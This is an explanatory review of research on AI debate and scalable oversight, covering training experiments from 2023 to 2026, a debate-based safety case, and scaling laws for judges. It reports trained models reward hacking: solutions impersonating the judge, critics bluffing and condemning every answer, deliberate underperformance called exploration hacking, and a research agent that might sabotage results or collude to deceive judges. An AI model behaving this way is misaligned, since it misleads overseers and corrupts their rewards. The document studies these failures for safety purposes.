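*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a team at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, follows the original idea closely. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward. With a critic added, a training step on a mathematics problem works like this:

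1. The model, as proposer, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as critic. It reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
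5. An update to the model's weights makes the text that earned more reward more likely in future.

To find out which text led to a win, the team varies one turn and keeps the earlier ones fixed. For example, if the model writes four critiques of the same solution and each receives eight verdicts, the critic might win two, two, six and one of them. The rewards are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.125, so the update favours critiques like the third. In the next step, the proposer faces a critic slightly more likely to write that kind of critique. Roughly half of each batch trains the model as proposer and half as critic.

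This training method doesn't use the correct answer, so it could in principle work on problems nobody can solve. For the same reason, a critique that misleads the judge gets the same reward as one that informs it.

### First attempts with hidden stories

Anthropic made the first attempt in 2023, using QuALITY stories that the judge could not see and models based on Claude 2. One model wrote an argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. The winning argument earned a positive reward and the losing one an equal negative reward, both larger when the judge was more certain. At the same time, Anthropic trained the judge on the correct answers to the training questions.

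After 50 training steps, the arguments were more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the gain in accuracy came from training the judge. For any given judge, stronger debaters did not clearly improve the verdicts.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies about QuALITY stories. Without this fine-tuning, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

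The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. It then wrote two versions of a speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The preferred version was the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The model was trained on many such pairs using direct preference optimisation, which made preferred speeches more likely.

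Training raised the debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although the training did not reward the debaters for accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants the same way. The judge accepted the consultants' answers 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

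They then tested how much of debate's advantage came from having an opponent who replies. The table gives the judge's accuracy at each stage of training.

| What the judge read | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

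Seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between consultancy and debate come from the judge hearing both sides. At most two come from the debaters' replies, and verdicts were just as accurate in single-turn debates, where nobody could reply. Either these small models were poor at refutation or the judge made little use of it.

Debaters and consultants differed more clearly in what they learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Consultants quoted less, though this varied a lot, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they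 had partly learned the peculiarities of the original judge.

The gain in accuracy is small, and it comes from a setting that suits debate. When the judge can't see the story, a debater that learns to quote more will almost certainly be more useful. In mathematics the judge can see the whole problem, so debaters can't help just by quoting more.

### Evolving persuasive prompts

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) improved the models' prompts without changing their weights. It began with 35 prompts, five for each of seven styles of argument, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Models using these prompts debated hidden QuALITY stories in a tournament. The worse half of the prompts in each style was discarded, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. This continued for 20 generations.

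Reedi and colleagues compared rewarding persuasion with rewarding truth by running two versions of the tournament that differed only in scoring. In one, a prompt scored by winning debates. In the other, a pair of prompts scored together whenever the judge chose the correct answer. The gap in accuracy between training questions and new ones was up to 13.94% smaller for the prompts evolved to persuade than for those evolved for truth, and their accuracy on the new questions was as good or better.

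This supports the idea that competition can produce useful arguments without an answer key. However, some training sets contained as few as three questions, which prompts rewarded for correct answers could easily overfit. In one run, Reedi and colleagues also found that prompts with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. But that figure includes a style they had deliberately evolved to debate badly, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is among competent debaters. In another run, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two generations, which is a reason to worry about longer training, even if judges were still doing well at that point.

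### Two experiments with mathematics

In 2026, two teams used reinforcement learning to train much stronger models to debate mathematics. Both let the proposer write its own solution instead of assigning it an answer, and both used the correct answers mainly to measure the results.

| | Qwen3 experiment | Google DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
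| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems | Private set, similar to a US contest for strong school students |
| Room for improvement | Little, until the team restricted the model's reasoning | Substantial |
| Solutions during training | Improved | Improved, then held steady |
| Judge during training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable much longer |

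With the Llama judge, the Qwen3 model's final accuracy after debate training was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on the true answers, as supporters of debate would hope. But when the critic had the last word, it learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly believed it. The same happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. These findings come from one run of each version.

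The solutions kept improving while the judge rejected more of them, probably because training compares solutions with one another. A judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones is a very poor one, but correct solutions still receive twice as much reward on average.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that Qwen3 and its judge had both nearly mastered these problems before training began. The DeepMind team chose problems that its model still had to learn to solve. The model started out slightly worse at them than its judge, which solved 66.7% alone, but it soon overtook the judge.

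Without a critic, the DeepMind model's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to claim authority and skip steps, and by late in training nearly every solution included text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's written checks became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but reached a higher peak and stayed there.

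| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution alone | 72.63% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on true answers is the ceiling here, so the performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point gain it represents, and it is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. The debate figure combines four runs with different limits or instructions for the critic, and the baseline combines three runs.

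The team could find the peak in accuracy only because it had the true answers. A developer training a model on open-ended research would see the reward rising and have no way of knowing that the work was getting worse. For that developer, a method that holds its accuracy after the peak is worth more than one with a slightly higher peak.

### How the judge lost track

The DeepMind team defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

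*MCC* = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The judge accepts *TP* correct solutions and *FP* wrong ones, and it rejects *TN* wrong solutions and *FN* correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of these and 5 of the 25 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. If the proposer then learns to be more convincing, and the judge accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, the proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94 and the MCC drops to 0.34, although the number of correct solutions hasn't changed. In the DeepMind experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

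Tricks also seem to generalize more easily than skills. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The difference was smaller when the reward came from the judge. A proof technique may help with only one kind of problem, whereas a weakness in the judge is present in all of them. If cheating works on even a few problems, it could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

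Two simpler remedies made things worse. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. The team also briefly tried a critic that did not learn during training, but it did no better than having no critic.

That last result conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic was enough when they selected arguments instead of training on them. Selection works on one problem at a time, so it can't produce tricks that a model learns on some problems and reuses on others. A fixed critic may be good enough until such tricks appear. DeepMind's test of fixed critics was only preliminary, and neither team has settled the question.

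### Keeping the critic in check

The DeepMind critic also caused problems in early runs, when its critiques had no length limit. The critiques grew longer, the judge favored them for their length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem, while accuracy collapsed. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit, but left its private reasoning unlimited.

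In both 2026 experiments, a critic with too much freedom learned to win without being right, which makes the experiments look more alike than their main results suggest. The team expects debate training to normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Its critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

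The word limit stopped the collapse but did not make the critic honest. Late in training, the critic still pointed out real gaps, but it also criticized trivial ambiguities and used emphatic language. It rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even in runs with instructions to do so, because the reward for winning had overridden the instructions.

The blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that the critic's underhanded tactics are partly acceptable. Developers will keep only the proposer's first answer, so the critic can argue as forcefully as possible regardless of who is right, as a lawyer would. A proposer trained against such a critic should learn to write solutions that are both correct and convincing. The post admits, however, that the critic's tactics do not inspire confidence.

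The limit may also lead a judge to accept a subtly wrong solution, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain fully. This could be one reason accuracy stopped short of the ceiling, though the team does not know the cause.

Another experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The team rewarded a critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, using true answers that the critic never saw. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model learned to tell whether a solution was correct reasonably well when that was its only task. It had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge tended to stick to its verdict.

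### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer work through most problems itself and had to rely on what the debaters wrote. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further. With that rebuttal, accuracy on new problems nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone.

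The normal judge did not benefit from a rebuttal, much as later turns had no measurable benefit in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The difference is consistent with the idea that extra rounds matter when a judge can't check the work alone. Debate was designed for that situation, so this is one of the paper's more encouraging results.

The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed by attributing things to the proposer that it had not written, and the proposer responded with accusations and emphasis of its own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. This may be because each side's bluffs made the other's less effective, but the team cannot fully explain how debate protects the judge.

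### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for a system trained by debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

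The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. Debates about its actions continue to train it while it is in use. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The argument that this is safe has four parts:

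1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. Models that play it that well give correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make this argument convincingly in 2025. The 2026 training experiments provide some of the evidence they asked for, mostly about the second and third parts.

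On the first part, the DeepMind team had proposers from one stage of training face critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for only about the first quarter. After that, neither made consistent progress, but they did not obviously cycle through the same strategies either. This suggests that the training was stable, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. But the critic's unused ability to recognise errors suggests that the models had not found the best strategies available.

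A model might also deliberately avoid good strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider it a major gap in their argument. The DeepMind team instructed its proposer to give wrong answers, and training soon taught it to ignore the instruction. But the team calls this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model learned in training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found early signs that training can correct models more slowly on topics where they have learned or been told to underperform, especially when judges are weak or debates are long.

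The second part has support from mathematics, where training by debate did improve the answers. However, Buhl and colleagues wanted a game in which both debaters are honest when they play their best, and neither experiment produced an honest critic. The DeepMind team has relaxed this requirement to honesty in the proposer's first answer only. That may be enough for a finished product, but it demands more of the judge, who has to reach the right verdict with help from a critic that may mislead.

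In the safety case, the judge is a model that imitates human judgment, so human judgment must be free of large systematic errors. The 2026 training experiments used no human judges, so the closest evidence comes from prompted debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but did not reliably help weaker models, which makes them worry about fully automated training. Liu and colleagues found that people are susceptible to manipulative rhetoric, and training would reward debaters for finding it.

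Obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find, also remain untested. Contest problems have short solutions and definite answers, so a capable critic can usually hope to find the mistake. Buhl and colleagues note that experienced researchers often judge research plans by a sense of what will work that they can't easily turn into a step-by-step argument, so debate may work badly for such plans even when everyone is honest.

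The DeepMind result is useful for the third part because the safety case calls for training to continue throughout the system's use. With continued training, a proposer without a critic got worse, while debate held up through many further steps. But the new problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A research agent would meet new kinds of work and might behave differently once it was in use.

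The fourth part depends on numbers that nobody has yet. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% are wrong, it has about 10 errors to use for sabotage, so sabotage that needed 50 would probably fail. The DeepMind model was wrong on about 25% of its problems even at its peak, which would mean 250 errors. Most of its errors were probably honest mistakes, since the model trained on true answers was still wrong on about 23%. But Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers and assume that every error does as much damage as possible, so their argument needs a much lower error rate.

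Even a low error rate would not be enough where a single error could be disastrous. Continued training corrects a system only after it has acted, so Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where it would take many bad actions to cause serious harm. They suggest that early systems could do safety research in such settings, and that debating actions before the system takes them might extend the method to riskier work.

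Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, in which one debater estimates how likely the other's subclaims are to be true. Neither mathematics experiment used this protocol. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first complete test of it with reinforcement learning, using long-text questions with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, they found that the incentives still went wrong.

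## How far the experiments depended on capable models

Debate and sandwiching depended on capable models to different degrees. People could play both sides of a debate, and did so from 2018 onwards. Sandwiching as Cotra designed it and training by debate both require a model, but weak models were only one of the obstacles to these experiments.

### When models met each requirement

| Requirement | First study whose model met it | Date | How well |
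|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a whole story | Bowman and colleagues | November 2022 | 67% of answers right at best, more than people managed in five minutes |
| Beating non-experts | Bowman and colleagues | November 2022 | 66% on exam questions at best, compared with 57% for people alone |
| Replying to an opponent | Khan and colleagues | February 2024 | The honest model failed to answer its opponent in 26% of mistaken debates, compared with 21% for human debaters in 2023 |
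| Defending a false answer well | Liu, Salvi and colleagues | 2025 | Misled people more often than paid human persuaders did, though on short quizzes |
| Improving at both solving and criticising under training | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | August 2026 | The critic improved at winning, but not reliably at being right |
| Standing in for a human judge | Disputed | – | In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but not most model judges |

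The dates depend on how well a model must perform to count as capable. GPT-4 took part in debates about whole stories in 2023, but it rarely replied to its opponent and was bad at lying. The date for replying uses human debaters as the standard, and later experiments found that replies often made little difference to the verdict.

Whether a model can stand in for a human judge is disputed, partly because the two can be equally accurate yet reach different verdicts. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, people and GPT-4o were each right about 70% of the time, but they reached the same verdict only 68% of the time. They would have agreed 58% of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated, so their mistakes overlapped somewhat but often differed.

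### Experiments that people could run instead

Irving and colleagues planned to use human debaters for some tests "until natural language capabilities progress further". A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued against waiting for better models. Irving and Askell wrote that debates in ordinary language were "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems" and proposed that people take the models' place. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" method in research on computer interfaces, in which a person secretly does the machine's work, though in their experiments everyone would know that people were standing in for the models.

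Experiments with human debaters produced some of the most important findings about debate. People discovered obfuscated arguments while debating physics puzzles, and the two null results of 2022 also came from arguments that people had written. The human part of the 2023 experiment could have taken place years earlier, since it needed stories, questions with reliable answers, software to mark quotations and people willing to argue, none of which required a language model.

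Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results, mainly because of the design, engineering and logistics. According to Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the students came in for several hours a week over several months. The project produced 413 sessions, including those with GPT-4.

Debates between subject experts would have been harder still to arrange. Irving and Askell expected these experts to be expensive and often unpractised at lying, since most experts only try to tell the truth about their field. ESSEC Metalab, a research group at a French business school, says in a review of their paper that language models have removed this obstacle because every social scientist now has access to capable debaters.

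Experiments with human debaters also can't show how well debate would work against the best possible liar. Michael and colleagues suggest that finding the strongest dishonest strategies may become practical only with AI systems that debate well.

### Experiments that needed a model

A human expert could answer a layperson's questions in a sandwiching experiment, but would be a poor substitute for a model that makes things up, accepts false corrections and retains nothing when the conversation restarts. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment developed their strategies in response to these behaviors, so the experiment would have been hard to run much before 2022.

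Training by debate needs a model even more clearly, because a researcher can pay a student to win but cannot adjust the student's habits after every verdict over thousands of debates. Bowman remarked that in the 2023 experiment, cookies and praise replaced a reinforcement learning reward. Khan and colleagues' comparison of 20 debaters of different strengths would also have been impractical with people, who differ in many ways besides their skill at debating.

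Making debate training work in 2026 took more than better models. The Google DeepMind team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. The experiment's date in the table therefore reflects engineering and the choice of problems as well as the model's ability.

### When a failure is uninformative

In other cases researchers had a usable model, but it was so weak that a failure would not have been evidence against debate. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes earlier attempts at Anthropic in which models ignored their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. Each model in the 2023 training experiment therefore wrote only an opening statement, in which it tried to anticipate objections.

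The project's main question was whether models like Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate at all. Radhakrishnan set three conditions before starting any training:

- The model had to argue sensibly for both right and wrong answers, without refusing or becoming obviously confused.
- Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts had to make it win more often.
- A judge who read the arguments had to do better than one who saw only the question and the answers.

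Claude 2 met these conditions. Stronger debaters still did not make a given judge clearly more accurate, and Radhakrishnan thought the limited ability of current models was a more likely reason than a flaw in debate.

In 2023 it was reasonable to guess that the models were too weak, but any failure could be explained that way. The explanation is convincing only if better models later succeed under similar conditions, as GPT-4-Turbo did in a February 2024 study by Khan and colleagues.

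Only about six months separate that paper from the last sessions with GPT-4 at New York University, so better models may not be the whole explanation. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from October 2024, Julian Michael credited Khan and colleagues with getting models to debate and persuade well through "appropriate prompting". Some of the delay that seemed to be due to weak models probably occurred because researchers were still learning how to use them.

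By 2026, weak debaters were no longer a plausible explanation when debate failed to help judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 argued well enough to improve human verdicts. When model judges gained nothing from a debate, one likely reason was that they could recognise errors about as well as the critic could, as in some of the pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

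### Other reasons for the delay

**Context length.** The stories in the 2023 experiment averaged about 6,300 tokens, and Michael and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could process 32,000. Bowman said in December 2023 that models could "just barely" start to do such a task nine months earlier. This explains why models did not debate the stories sooner, but not why they did not debate other subjects, since a physics puzzle takes up only a paragraph.

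QuALITY provided many suitable questions at the end of 2021, but Bowman pointed out that if a debate goes on long enough, the debaters will have quoted the entire story, and the judge can then read it all. At the maximum quoting rate in the 2023 experiment, this would take about 55 rounds.

Bowman's group helped create GPQA, a set of science questions that take specialist training to answer. Scientists from other fields do poorly on them even after searching online for half an hour or more. When the questions came out in late 2023, GPT-4 with a search tool got only 39% right, and Bowman said that models at the time were not good enough to debate them. Kenton and colleagues ran such debates in 2024, once a capable enough model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was available.

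Suitable questions were more often scarce than capable models. Radhakrishnan called the lack of tasks and data the biggest bottleneck, and Julian Michael said that repeatable settings for sandwiching were difficult to devise. Existing questions also become too easy as models improve, and they were nearly too easy for the Qwen3 model before its debate training began. A model judge may also have seen the story behind a question during training, which would let it answer from memory and ignore the debate.

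Training to be helpful and honest may explain both GPT-4's unconvincing lies and the concessions that Khan and colleagues had to discourage with new prompts. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the persuader in Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quizzes, had also been trained this way, so such training can weaken a test without making it impossible.

Michael and colleagues warn against practising debate only with models inclined to be honest. Some dishonest strategies might then first appear in much more capable systems, before honest debaters have learned to counter them.

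A shortage of researchers also limited the experiments. In 2019 most AI safety researchers worked on machine learning, and Irving and Askell did not think this background was enough to design good experiments on people. When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it said it was only starting this research and was hiring social scientists to do it. The three experiments with human debaters in 2022 and 2023 all came from one group. Julian Michael said in 2024 that making debate competitive would probably take as much investment as companies put into RLHF, which few organisations could afford.

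No one has measured how much each of these factors contributed. For the years before 2022, the shortage of people and suitable questions seems the best explanation, because debates between humans needed neither a long context window nor a model that would lie. Model ability matters more for the following two years, when researchers had the questions and were trying to replace the human debaters.

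### How success falls as the gap grows

A different problem with strong models is that the judge may fall too far behind them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. They had 13 language models with a wide range of abilities debate and judge 20 questions from each of four datasets, including QuALITY and TruthfulQA. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could not see any text the question was about.

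Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, as Khan and colleagues had, but treated each debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, which the judge wins by reaching the right verdict. A judge with the same rating as the debaters should win 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower about 9% of the time. Each model has separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, and these measure only its skill in the debate game. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model with a 400-point lead there should win about 91% of comparisons.

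Engels and colleagues then examined how skill at debate changes with a model's general ability. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably more successful debaters. The researchers expected the debater result, since a stronger model helps both sides of a debate. QuALITY and a set of logic problems showed a similar pattern. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, neither judge nor debater ratings changed much.

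Based on these trends, a judge 400 points behind the debaters in general ability would succeed an estimated 51.7% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. That success rate corresponds to a judge rated 12 points above the debaters in the debate game itself, assuming a single judge and no intermediate steps. A 400-point gap in general ability is therefore much less damaging than a 400-point gap in the game.

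Engels and colleagues also considered closing the gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each stage is easier, but all of them have to succeed. Two stages both succeed 56% of the time if each works 75% of the time, but only 49% of the time if each works 70% of the time. The 51.7% estimate already assumes the best number of stages.

The estimate is rough because the weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart, so no pair had a gap of 400, and 20 questions per dataset is a small sample. Chatbot Arena ratings also reflect people's preferences as well as models' abilities. A more capable judge can answer more TruthfulQA questions unaided, so it could have scored higher without being better at weighing arguments. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the ratings do not place human judges on the same scale.

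Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made a judge more accurate. Engels and colleagues compared debaters by general ability instead of persuasiveness, and mostly found that greater ability neither helped nor hurt. The debaters in both experiments opposed each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Why stronger models are harder to judge

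A capable debater makes an experiment worth running because it can find the decisive evidence and defend a false answer convincingly. The same abilities make its mistakes harder to notice. Irving and Askell pointed out that this can happen without any intent to deceive. A system trained on people's judgments may have no standard of truth other than which answers people prefer, so its errors may become more plausible as it improves.

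Debaters can also argue about subjects the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagined two debaters arguing about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters would have to narrow their disagreement to one small inference. The judge might not know what a "forgetful functor" is, but could still see that if there is only one, and each has only one "left adjoint", then there is only one such adjoint. This works only if the debaters agree on the premises and someone can find the faulty step. Bowman said his group's version of debate cannot help if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

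A judge sometimes needs to do more than recognise a flaw. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, regardless of the reasoning. The answer may be right even if the critic exposes a real flaw in the solution, so the judge has to work it out independently, which is much harder than checking one step. The weaker the judge is relative to the models it is judging, the less often it will be able to do this.

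Letting the judge remain undecided is one way to limit the damage. Bowman's group accepted that many debates might end without a clear verdict, as long as the confident verdicts were right. Michael and colleagues go further, suggesting that in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has positively proved its answer. That would protect them from some convincing but false arguments. It would also make debate less powerful than originally proposed, because judges could no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence that the claim is true.
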